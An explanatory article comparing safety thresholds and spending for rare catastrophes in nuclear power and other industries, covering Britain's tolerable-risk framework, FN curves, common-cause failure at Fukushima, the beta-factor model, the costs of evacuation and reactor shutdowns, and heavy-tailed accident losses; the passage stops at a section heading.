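# Safety thresholds and safety spending for rare catastrophes: nuclear power compared with aviation, rail and other industries

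## How rare and frequent accidents are compared

Safety regulators set limits on how often serious accidents may happen and decide how much operators must spend to make them rarer. Both kinds of rule differ from industry to industry, and it is not obvious whether nuclear power should be regulated differently from aviation and rail. A reactor accident can spread radioactive material over land far from the power station and cause cancers decades later. The worst case in aviation and rail is bounded, because a crash can kill only the people on board and those in its path.

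Much of the vocabulary for comparing rare and frequent accidents comes from Britain, where one framework covers reactors, chemical plants and building sites. In 1986 the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. In 2001 *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to work hazards in general. HSE still uses this framework.

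### Expected loss, individual risk and societal risk

The expected loss of an activity is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all outcomes, usually per year. HSE called this quantity "detriment" and said a complete figure would let a government compare nuclear power with fossil fuels, or the risk of an accident with a steady harm such as nitrate in drinking water. But HSE judged that there was not yet an agreed way to value all the harms, which range from abandoned land to political shock. In practice, analysts mostly count deaths.

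In an average century, hypothetical activity A has 100 accidents that kill one person each, and hypothetical activity B has one accident that kills 100 people. Both have the same expected loss of one death a year.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives it as the yearly probability of an accident times the probability that the person dies if the accident happens. For a real plant, analysts imagine a person at a fixed spot nearby, estimate how often each important part fails and how much gas or radioactivity would escape, allow for the weather and the chance that the person is indoors, and add up the results for all causes. For A and B, suppose 100,000 people share the danger equally. One of them dies each year under A, while B carries a 1 in 100 chance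 each year that 100 of them die. Each person's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year in both cases, so someone who cared only about their own safety would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

Societal risk is the yearly chance of accidents that harm many people at once. It can be high even where every individual risk is low. In HSE's example, no shopper spends long enough in a supermarket near a chemical plant to run much risk, but the building is always full, so a major accident at the plant would harm many people.

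An activity can kill many people in total without causing a large accident. TU Delft describes a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. With 10 million, it is 100 deaths a year, and the public may well be indignant, although the risk from each car is the same. Those deaths still happen one at a time, so the popular car is a larger version of activity A, and we can't use it to draw conclusions about B.

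### How to read an FN curve

The usual graph of societal risk is the FN curve. Its horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and its vertical axis is the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. At N = 10, for example, the curve shows how often accidents kill ten or more people. An accident with 100 deaths also counts as an accident with ten or more, so the curve can fall or stay level as N grows, but it can't rise.

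Activity A's curve has a height of 1 at N = 1 and zero after that. Activity B's curve has a height of 0.01 from N = 1 to N = 100. Although the curves have different shapes, both activities have the same expected deaths per year. This is the sum of the curve's heights at every whole number of deaths, which is 1 for A and 100 × 0.01 = 1 for B.

The standard deviation, which measures how far yearly death tolls scatter around their average, also differs between rare, large accidents and frequent, small ones. A TU Delft textbook compares a system that kills one person with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and one that kills 100 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year for both, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the small accident and about 1 for the large one (the textbook's table mistakenly gives 0.1 for both). For A and B, the standard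 deviations are 1 and 10 deaths a year if accidents strike at random.

Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. In 2001, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 people or more at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warned against applying it to very different hazards such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

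If B were such a site, its accident frequency of 1 in 100 a year would be fifty times the limit. A could never break the limit, because no accident of type A kills 50 people. A single point on the graph doesn't show whether the rule is stricter for catastrophes, because that depends on the limits for accidents of other sizes. If ten times the deaths always calls for a tenth of the frequency, A and B both exceed the limit by a factor of 100. B would exceed it by more than A only if the line were steeper.

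### Where the probabilities come from

Activity A will have about ten accidents in ten years, enough for a regulator to estimate their frequency fairly well. If B's accidents happen at random and average one a century, about 37 centuries in every 100 will have none. Ten years without an accident are weak evidence of B's true rate, because the chance of such a run is 90% if the rate is one accident a century and 61% if it is five.

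HSE's estimates for Great Britain also rely less on counting and more on judgement as accidents become rarer. Fires that killed ten or more people happened about once a year, so HSE could count them. It estimated the yearly chance of an air crash with 500 deaths at 1 in 1,000, scaling down from very limited world experience. For a major accident at Canvey Island, with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries, it estimated a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, based on expert judgement about equipment, chemicals and local conditions.

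For accidents too rare to count, engineers use probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from the failure rates of parts, human errors and outside hazards. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to go wrong after each one, and assign a probability to every step. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million yearly chance that the pumps fail and the reactor keeps running. A full assessment repeats this for thousands of sequences and adds up the results. For a reactor, one common result is the core damage frequency, the calculated yearly chance that the fuel suffers severe damage.

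HSE warned against taking a calculated chance of 1 in a million literally, because no one can be certain that the analysts have overlooked nothing. It judged that good design could keep the human errors that are hardest to quantify from raising the chance of a large release by as much as ten times, which is still a wide margin. Similarly, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became Britain's separate nuclear regulator in 2014, wrote in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that accidents with large consequences and low frequencies usually involve more uncertainty because there is little historical experience of them.

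### How safeguards fail, and how large the accident is

Multiplying the probabilities in the pump example is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the same event can stop the pumps and disable the shutdown system, the chance of losing both may be far higher than 1 in 10 million. The failure of several safeguards from one cause is called common-cause failure. An older term, "common-mode failure", strictly refers to parts that fail in the same way.

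HSE illustrated the problem with a reactor that needs emergency pumps in case the main ones fail. The assessor asks for two, so that one can cover for the other, but both turn out to run on the same electricity supply, and a power cut would stop them both. The remedy is to drive one by electricity and the other by steam. Dissimilar equipment helps less with complicated tasks. In software experiments, designers who worked separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

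People can also be a common cause. At Three Mile Island, the American reactor that lost its cooling in 1979, operators misread their instruments and deliberately turned off the core's emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled one safety device after another so they could run a test.

Common-cause failure describes how safeguards fail, whether the resulting harm is large or small. It is therefore not specific to catastrophic industries, although the best-known examples are nuclear. The grid sorts four accidents from HSE's lists of past disasters by how their safeguards failed and how much harm followed.

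| | Bounded worst case | Worst case reaches far beyond the site |
|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | Clapham Junction, 1988: defective wiring led to a signal failure, and trains collided | Johnstown, Pennsylvania, 1889: a dam burst and killed about 2,000 people |
| One cause defeats several safeguards | *Titanic*, 1912: one collision flooded more watertight compartments than the ship could lose | Chernobyl, 1986: operators disabled successive safety devices for a test |

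All four boxes have an occupant. Aviation has its own common causes: contaminated fuel could stop every engine of an airliner at once, and the worst case would still be the people on board and those on the ground below. (That can be more than the passenger list. HSE put the chance of an aircraft hitting a full football stadium at 1 in 100 million a year. Bounded does not mean small.)

Common-cause failures raise the line on an FN curve, because they make accidents more frequent than one would calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures. The size of the worst possible accident determines how far to the right the line extends. Common causes are therefore a good reason to distrust a calculated frequency, but they have no bearing on whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

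### What a prevented death is worth

To compare safety with its cost, governments give it a monetary value. The value of preventing a fatality, which US agencies call the value of a statistical life, is the sum that an official appraisal assigns to preventing one statistical death. The name misleads people, because the sum is not the price of an identified person's life. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, and explained that this meant the average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each pay £10, they spend £1 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them. Researchers estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or by observing what they already pay to reduce risks or accept for taking them.

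If each death is valued at £2 million, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, activities A and B each cause £2 million of expected harm a year. A device that halved the number of accidents in either activity would be worth £1 million a year.

In 2001 HSE doubled the value it places on preventing a death when the death is from cancer, on the view that people will pay more to avoid it, and planned research to check whether that was right. The doubling matters for nuclear power because most deaths from a reactor accident would be cancers, but it depends only on the cause of death and applies equally to one victim and to 100. There is also an argument for giving cancer deaths less weight, because by HSE's earlier estimate a fatal cancer from radiation takes about 15 years of life and a sudden accidental death about 35. Counting years lost would give a cancer death 0.43 of the weight of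 a sudden death, and doubling that would bring it to 0.86, close to the full weight of a sudden death.

### The duty to reduce risk

British law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The courts have interpreted this to mean that an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so operators must sometimes spend more on a measure than its benefit is worth. Analysts express this as a disproportion factor, the number by which they multiply a measure's benefit before comparing it with the cost. With a factor of 3, the operator of A or B would have to buy the device that halves accidents at any price up to £3 million a year. Neither the courts nor the regulators have fixed the factor, though HSE expects it to rise with the level of risk.

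Around this duty HSE built a framework of three regions. For the risk of death to an individual, its boundaries are as follows.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops or changes, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the upper and lower boundaries | The operator reduces the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate |
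| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually press for more |

A "tolerable" risk is one that people live with for some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible. This is different from an acceptable risk. The regions are policy, not law. ONR points out that the legal duty applies at every level of risk, and that inspectors use the regions mainly to decide where to direct their attention. Inspectors look first for established good practice, so often nobody calculates costs. Explicit calculations are used where good practice is unclear or the possible consequences are high. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that industry widely uses HSE's boundaries, which are clear for individual risk but only guidance for societal risk. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors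 but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

ALARP by itself treats A and B the same. Each person's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year under both activities, which falls in the tolerable region, and the same disproportion factor multiplies the same benefit. A regulator can still treat B more strictly, because HSE's framework ranks activities by "societal concerns" as well as by individual risk. The framework therefore allows a higher factor for B but doesn't give a reason to use one.

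### Five reasons for treating the rare catastrophe differently

Expected value alone gives no reason to spend more on B than on A. People who think regulators should spend more on B have offered five reasons.

1. The death toll leaves out damage. A large accident can also empty towns, ruin farmland and shut down other plants.
2. Losses may have a heavy tail, a distribution in which the few largest events make up most of the total. An average taken from a run of ordinary years would then usually come out too low.
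3. Nobody can check the probability of a very rare accident against experience. The calculated figure may be far too low, and a stricter limit leaves room for the error.
4. Operators may not bear the full loss. A company can lose no more than it owns, and the law may cap its liability below even that, so its own interest will not lead it to spend enough.
5. Many deaths at once may be worse than the same number apart, either as a moral matter or because the public feels them to be. Acting on this view means catastrophe weighting: counting one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

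Most of these arguments are consistent with expected value. If B's accident also did £1 billion of damage to land and property, its expected loss would rise from £2 million a year to £12 million, which would justify six times the spending without giving the deaths any special weight. Doubt about the probability can also raise the expected loss. Someone who is 90% sure that B's accident comes once a century, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it comes once a decade, should plan on almost two accidents a century. Heavy tails mean that the average must be estimated with care. Limited liability explains why a regulator has to compel spending that the operator would not choose, but it does not change the right amount to spend.

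Only aversion to many deaths at once requires a different kind of calculation, and official practice on this is unsettled. In 1992 HSE wrote of "society's known extra aversion to multiple loss of life" and said that a full count of societal harm should allow for it. In 2001, however, HSE applied a premium to the value of preventing a fatality only for cancer.

HSE thought that people take a single large accident more seriously partly because it brings disruption, economic loss and questions about who was responsible. If so, a regulator who counts the ruined land and also gives extra weight to deaths in a catastrophe may be counting some of the same harm twice. Public concern also does not depend only on the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced a licensing system for adventure centres, although HSE recorded that the historic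 risk of death was low.

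## Fukushima: one cause, many failed safeguards, and the full bill

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan in March 2011 was a common-cause failure, in which one tsunami disabled nearly every source of electricity on the site and three reactors melted down. Radiation has killed very few people, but the accident forced whole towns to evacuate and will cost Japan more than ¥20 trillion. An estimate of the expected loss could therefore have been wrong about both the probability and the harm. Multiplying the failure rates of separate generators as if they were independent would have put the probability far too low, and counting only radiation deaths would have missed almost all of the harm.

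### How one wave disabled the safeguards

A reactor that has shut down still gives off heat, and its fuel will melt unless something carries that heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi, almost all the cooling equipment needed electricity, even if only for its controls. The station drew power from the grid, with diesel generators in case the grid failed and batteries in case the generators did.

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were already off for maintenance. The shaking cut the site off from the grid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), pointed out that the station's seven power lines were not fully separate. Six came from the same substation, and several shared pylons. The collapse of one pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6.

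Twelve of the 13 generators then started. The other was out of service for inspection. The main wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. It was roughly 13 m high, and the ground around Units 1 to 4 was only 10 m above sea level. According to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), water up to 5.5 m deep surrounded the buildings and entered through doorways, air intakes and openings for cables and pipes. Eleven of the 12 generators stopped supplying power. The accompanying grid lists what each unit lost, including its main switchgear, the circuit-breaker cabinets that carry power to the pumps.

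| Unit | Diesel generators | Main switchgear | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both flooded in the basement | Flooded | Flooded |
| 2 | One flooded; one stayed dry, but its switchboard flooded | Flooded | Flooded |
| 3 | Both flooded in the basement | Flooded | Dry, but ran down |
| 4 | One already out of service; one stayed dry, but its switchboard flooded | Flooded | Flooded |
| 5 | Both lost | Flooded | Dry |
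| 6 | Two lost; one kept running | Three sets stayed dry | Dry |

Even if the grid had come back that evening, Units 1 to 5 had no working switchgear to deliver the current.

In the 1990s the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had added three air-cooled generators on ground floors, rather than seawater-cooled ones in basements. None of the three flooded, but the two that served Units 2 and 4 were useless because they fed their power through basement switchboards that did flood. Only the one at Unit 6 had dry switchgear, and it kept Units 5 and 6 cool. TEPCO had chosen air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity, so it was partly luck that this generator didn't depend on seawater.

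The flood also crippled equipment that could have worked without the generators. Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the reactor for about ten hours without pumps, but operators had been opening and closing its valves to control the reactor's pressure, and the valves were shut when the wave hit. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. Unit 3's ran for about 20 hours. Unit 2's ran for nearly three days without electricity to control it, much longer than expected. In the dark control rooms, operators revived some instruments with car batteries. They also struggled to open the valves that lower a reactor's pressure, and the remaining pumps couldn't force water in until the pressure fell. All three reactors melted down within about three days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the reactor buildings.

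A parliamentary inquiry suspected that the earthquake, not the flooding, stopped one of Unit 1's generators. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) later concluded that flooding disabled that power system too.

The IAEA judged that the emergency power supply formally met the international requirements of the time. Designers had to assume that any single component might fail, and two generators per unit satisfied that requirement. But nobody had systematically checked what could disable both generators at once, and such a check could have revealed the danger of a flood.

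### The height of the wave and the height of the ground

When TEPCO obtained its permits, it expected a tsunami of at most 3.1 m, based on the waves that reached Japan after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. It raised the estimate to 5.7 m in 2002 and 6.1 m in 2009, and protected the seawater pumps to about that height. But in 2008, TEPCO had run trial calculations for a larger offshore earthquake, which gave waves of up to 10.2 m and water reaching as high as 15.7 m on land. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) identifies 2008 as the missed opportunity, because tsunami countermeasures were up for decision that year and TEPCO postponed them.

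The Onagawa power station was closer to the earthquake, 80 km from the epicentre compared with Fukushima Daiichi's 150 km, and was hit by a wave of about the same height. Its main buildings stood at 14.8 m and stayed above the water, and one of its five power lines survived. All three reactors were cold and stable within half a day. Onagawa's owner did not have a much better forecast, since early estimates of the typical tsunami there were also about 3 m, but it had built much higher than the forecast required. NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan's Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say* reports that the builders of Fukushima Daiichi had cut the ground down from 35 m to 10 m to make transport easier.

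Even so, Onagawa's margin was small. The ground was nominally 1.8 m higher than the wave, but the earthquake had lowered the nearby coast by more than a metre. Seawater still got into a basement and flooded cooling pumps, which stopped two of the generators.

Things other than high ground could also save a plant. At Fukushima Daini, 12 km south of Daiichi, the tsunami disabled most of the generators and seawater pumps. One power line from the grid kept working, so operators could still read their instruments. Staff replaced damaged motors, laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable and brought all four reactors under control within four days. The National Research Council thought the outcome could have been far worse without that line.

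### The beta-factor model

Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one generator fails when needed, and β the share of those failures that come from a cause disabling every generator together. The probability that all n generators fail is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose a reactor has three generators and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Suppose instead that 5% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The chance that all three fail independently is 0.0095 cubed, slightly less than one in a million. The total is about 5 in 10,000, some 500 times higher than if all failures were independent.

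| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | 5.01 in 10,000 |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | 5.00 in 10,000 |
| Three, plus one that shares nothing with them | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 1 million |

Adding more identical generators after the second barely lowers the risk, because the causes of failure they share keep it at or above 5 in 10,000. A fourth generator on high ground, with its own cooling, fuel and switchgear, lowers the risk a hundredfold because it shares nothing with the others.

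If the grid fails once every ten years and losing every generator leads to an accident costing £100 billion, the expected loss with three identical generators is about £5 million a year. A fourth identical generator would save about £8,500 a year, which would hardly cover its maintenance, while a fully separate one would save almost all of the expected loss.

An analyst who assumed independence would reject both. Three generators would then leave an expected loss of only £10,000 a year, so no further measure could be worth more than that. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending limit to just £100,000 a year, though the generator is really worth fifty times that. Gross disproportion protects against modest errors in a cost-benefit calculation, but not against a probability that is wrong by a factor of 500.

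Even if there were a 1 in 10 chance that whatever stopped the first three generators would also stop the separate fourth one, the fourth would still save £4.5 million a year. At Units 2 and 4, the switchboards were in the basement, so once the site flooded, the dry generators were almost certain to be useless too, and they saved nothing.

The beta-factor model also has limits. Analysts usually estimate β from records of ordinary failures, such as bad fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake, and those records do not include tsunamis. The calculation above treats the loss of the grid and the generators as separate events, but at Fukushima the same earthquake caused both. For a hazard like this, it is better to start with how often the hazard occurs. If a wave high enough to swamp the site comes once in 1,000 years and always leads to the £100 billion accident, the expected loss is £100 million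 a year, however reliable the generators are on an ordinary day. If it comes once in 10,000 years, the expected loss is £10 million a year, still twice the figure from the beta-factor model.

Nobody knew which of those rates was nearer the truth. The Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded about as much of the Sendai Plain, north of Fukushima, as the 2011 tsunami did, which hints at a rate of about one in 1,000 years. But TEPCO's trial calculation for a repeat of Jogan gave a wave of only about 9 m at Fukushima Daiichi, enough to submerge the seawater pumps at 4 m but not to reach the ground around the reactors. A 2005 official hazard map put the largest likely earthquake off that coast at magnitude 8.0, although after the 2004 Sumatra earthquake scientists had begun to warn that magnitude 9 was possible wherever one plate slides beneath another. When the rate is this uncertain, moving one generator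 and its switchgear uphill is attractive because it helps whichever estimate is right.

### What the accident cost

Japan's government has recognised one death from radiation. In 2018 the labour ministry accepted that a plant worker's fatal lung cancer was linked to exposure on the job. The United Nations committee that studies radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation.

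The evacuation killed many more people, including many who were old or ill and some who were moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. *For The First Time, World Learns Truth About Risk Of Nuclear* (2020), an article from the pro-nuclear campaign group Generation Atomic, gives 1,121 deaths from physical and mental exhaustion among evacuees in the first three years. Fukushima Prefecture's register of "disaster-related deaths" has since passed 2,300, but it overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation because it also includes people whom the earthquake and tsunami drove from their homes.

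At the peak in 2012, about 165,000 people from the prefecture were living elsewhere, including those who left without an evacuation order. The prefecture still counted roughly 25,000 in early 2025.

In December 2023 the government raised its estimate of the bill from ¥21.5 trillion to ¥23.4 trillion, about £130 billion at ¥180 to the pound. The next grid adds £2 million for each death, the round figure used for activities A and B.

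| Harm | Official figure | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from radiation | 1 | £0.002 billion |
| Disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture | More than 2,300 | £4.6 billion |
| Compensation | ¥9.2 trillion | £51 billion |
| Decontamination and storage of the soil | ¥6.2 trillion | £34 billion |
| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8 trillion | £44 billion |

The one recognised radiation death accounts for less than 0.002% of this total. All the deaths account for about 3%, and valuing each at £10 million would raise their share only to about 15%. Radiation may yet cause fatal cancers that nobody can trace to the accident, but 1,000 of them would add only £4 billion, even if each were valued at double the usual figure, as HSE did for cancer deaths in 2001.

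Some items on the list are imperfect measures of harm. Compensation is a transfer from TEPCO, which needed the state's help to pay, to the people who lost homes and work. It stands in for their losses, so adding those losses separately would count them twice. Some payments are for deaths that the grid also counts separately. The decommissioning figure is closer to a guess, because the damaged reactors hold an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris, and the first trial retrieval, in November 2024, removed less than a gram. The bill also leaves out uncompensated harm and the cost of the fuel that Japan burned while its other reactors were idle.

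Even with these corrections, deaths would not be the main harm from Fukushima. Zheng and colleagues argue that international safety goals are too narrow because they measure the danger of nuclear power by its effects on health, while Fukushima did most of its damage by contaminating land and displacing people. They want Japan's safety goals to limit contamination directly. An interim Japanese goal already does so, stating that the chance of a reactor releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, the long-lived substance most responsible for keeping land empty, should not exceed one in a million a year. That amount is about a hundredth of what Fukushima Daiichi released.

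This case for stricter nuclear limits doesn't depend on a special aversion to large accidents. If an accident costs £135 billion and deaths account for £5 billion of that, a regulator who counts only the deaths will require about a twenty-seventh of the prevention that expected value justifies. A plane crash also destroys property and disrupts business, but it doesn't close a district for a decade.

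### Was it worth moving people away?

Much of the £135 billion bill results from decisions people made after the accident, and some researchers think those decisions did more harm than good.

Philip Thomas, an engineer at the University of Bristol, developed the J-value to judge such decisions. It divides the cost of a safety measure by the most that would be reasonable to pay for the life expectancy it adds, so a result above 1 means that the measure costs too much. The maximum is based on the assumption that a person's quality of life depends on income, raised to a small power, multiplied by remaining life expectancy. It is the amount at which the lost income cancels out the gain in life expectancy. With a power of 0.1, for example, someone with 40 years left could reasonably give up 1% of income for life in exchange for about two more weeks, or about 17% for nine more months.

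Thomas's team also found a threshold of roughly nine months for Chernobyl. According to the University of Bristol, the J-value supported moving people who would have lost at least that much life expectancy by staying. *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to long-term relocation after both accidents. The Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people in 1986, and the researchers found this justified for between 26% and 62% of them. They could not justify the relocation of another 220,000 people after 1990. They estimated that 160,000 people were relocated after Fukushima and found no support for that policy.

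According to the Generation Atomic article, staying in the worst-affected town near Fukushima would have reduced residents' life expectancy by less than air pollution reduces Londoners', and deaths among evacuees shortened the average evacuee's life by more than staying would have. The researchers did, however, find that cleaning up land and banning contaminated food were good value.

The study is about long-term relocation, not the decisions made in the first days. On 12 March the government extended the evacuation zone from 10 km to 20 km a few hours after a reactor building exploded, when no one could say how much radioactivity would follow. A precaution can be justified by the evidence available at the time even if it later proves unnecessary. That defence weakens as time passes and more evidence becomes available. Four and a half years later, radiation measurements were plentiful, but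 about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the government had moved had not returned.

People also care about more than life expectancy. Parents may refuse to raise children on contaminated land even if living there would shorten life by only a few weeks on average, and a government has no right to make them return because of a calculation. But evacuees also lost their neighbours, farms and jobs, and the J-value leaves out most of that too. Including everything could strengthen the case against compulsory relocation and also support paying people who choose to leave.

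### What it cost to switch reactors off

After the accident, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied whether the higher prices caused deaths by discouraging people from heating their homes. Prices rose by as much as 38%, with larger increases in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the economists could compare changes in electricity use and cold-weather deaths across regions. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national figure would be about 4,600.

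That is far more than the recognised deaths from radiation, and about twice the prefecture's count of disaster-related deaths. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else changed winter deaths more in the regions where prices rose most. But the government was also urging people to save electricity, and the effect of those appeals is hard to separate from the effect of higher prices. The national figure is even less certain, because small towns differ from big cities in their housing, heating and age. The deaths also have to be weighed against any risk Japan avoided by keeping its reactors off until it had reviewed them.

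Germany responded to an accident 9,000 km away by closing about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and scheduling the rest for closure. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the phase-out cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power station's hourly output, then ran it with and without the closed reactors (Deschenes, *Out of phase*, 2022). Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost output, even after allowing for the faster growth of renewables.

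The published range is lower than the first estimate to make news. A 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, which the Washington Examiner reported as 1,100 additional deaths a year. The range depends on how one values a death from air pollution, since many of the victims are old and may lose only a few years of life.

Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the phase-out could seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the likelihood or cost of a reactor accident. A rough calculation supports them. Fukushima cost about €150 billion, so closures costing even €3 billion a year would have to prevent a 2% yearly chance of such an accident to break even. Spread over the eight reactors that closed in 2011, that is a yearly chance of 1 in 400 for each reactor. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would produce a Fukushima about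 once a year. If an accident in densely populated Germany cost ten times as much, the break-even rate would be one such accident somewhere in the world every nine years, which is still more often than they have happened.

### Does the reaction belong in the accident's cost?

A regulator choosing how much a plant must spend on prevention should count everything people will probably do after an accident, even if it is unwise, because preventing the accident avoids all of it. If a government would move 160,000 people after a meltdown, their relocation is a predictable consequence and the regulator should count it. A minister deciding after the accident whether to move them should consider only what moving them would achieve. The J-value study is relevant to the minister's decision, but it lowers the regulator's expected loss only if ministers are likely to act on it after the next accident.

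The main argument against counting the cost of overreaction is that it rewards overreaction, because operators must spend more to prevent an accident when the public fears it more, even if the fear is out of proportion. There may also be a cheaper remedy. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a large accident, and £40 billion of the damage would come from needless relocation, the expected loss from that relocation is £400,000 a year. If a better evacuation plan could remove most of that loss for £50,000 a year, the regulator should require the plan first and then count only the remaining loss.

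The German phase-out is harder to attribute to Fukushima. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power a decade before the accident, and in 2010 it had only postponed the closures. Deschenes traces opposition to nuclear power to the 1970s and cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of residents supported the phase-out. The accident brought the closures forward, so only the cost of closing early can count as its consequence. A Japanese regulator counting only costs to Japan would exclude even that cost, although moving a switchboard in Japan could have prevented it.

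The dispute over whether the reaction to the accident was excessive matters less to how much should be spent on safety than its prominence suggests. At a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance, a £135 billion accident has an expected loss of £1.35 million a year. Treating all the compensation as avoidable overreaction would lower that to about £0.8 million. Keeping the compensation and adding £60 billion for the German closures, near the top of the estimated range over nine years, would raise it to nearly £2 million. The highest figure is less than two and a half times the lowest, whereas assuming that three generators fail independently can make the probability wrong by a factor of 500.

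## What the accident record says about the worst losses

Calculating a reactor's risk part by part can give badly wrong answers, so some researchers estimate it from past accidents. Their results suggest that a few disasters account for most nuclear losses, so the expected loss depends heavily on how bad the worst possible accident could be. Reactors have also melted down more often than many calculations implied. Both findings rest on very few accidents, though, and one team raised its estimate of Chernobyl's cost about eightfold between two versions of the same study.

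### Ninety-nine accidents and a heavy tail

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, searched archives and news reports for nuclear accidents that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared losses from 99 of these accidents with those calculated in the Reactor Safety Study, a probabilistic safety assessment that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. (The paper dates the accidents 1952 to 2009 in one place and 1957 to 2011 in another.) Losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the 1975 study implied.

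The recorded losses fit a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^μ

X is the loss from one accident, x_min is the smallest loss in the data, and μ is the tail exponent. A smaller μ means a heavier tail. Sornette's team estimated μ at 0.7 ± 0.1.

With an exponent of 0.7, accidents that cost ten times as much are about a fifth as frequent, because 10^−0.7 is about 0.2. Accidents costing $10 billion to $100 billion therefore add about twice as much (10 × 0.2) to the expected loss as those costing $1 billion to $10 billion, and the next tenfold range adds twice as much again. With any exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite if there is no limit to what an accident can cost. With an exponent of 2, each range would add only a tenth as much as the one before, and the total would quickly approach a finite limit.

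Real losses must have some ceiling, M. The mean loss then grows roughly as M^(1 − μ), here M^0.3, so raising the ceiling tenfold about doubles the mean. The next table shows this for accidents that cost at least $20 million. Its thin-tailed column assumes that the chance of exceeding a given loss halves with every extra $165 million, which makes its mean equal to the heavy-tailed mean at the lowest ceiling.

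| Largest possible loss | Mean loss per accident, heavy tail (μ = 0.7) | Mean loss per accident, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $258 million | $258 million |
| $100 billion | $556 million | $258 million |
| $1 trillion | $1,153 million | $258 million |
| $10 trillion | $2,345 million | $258 million |

A regulator can ignore the worst imaginable accident if losses are thin-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, that accident determines how much safety spending is worthwhile. Aviation doesn't have this problem with either kind of tail, because the loss from its worst possible accident is bounded.

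### How a small error could hide a heavy tail

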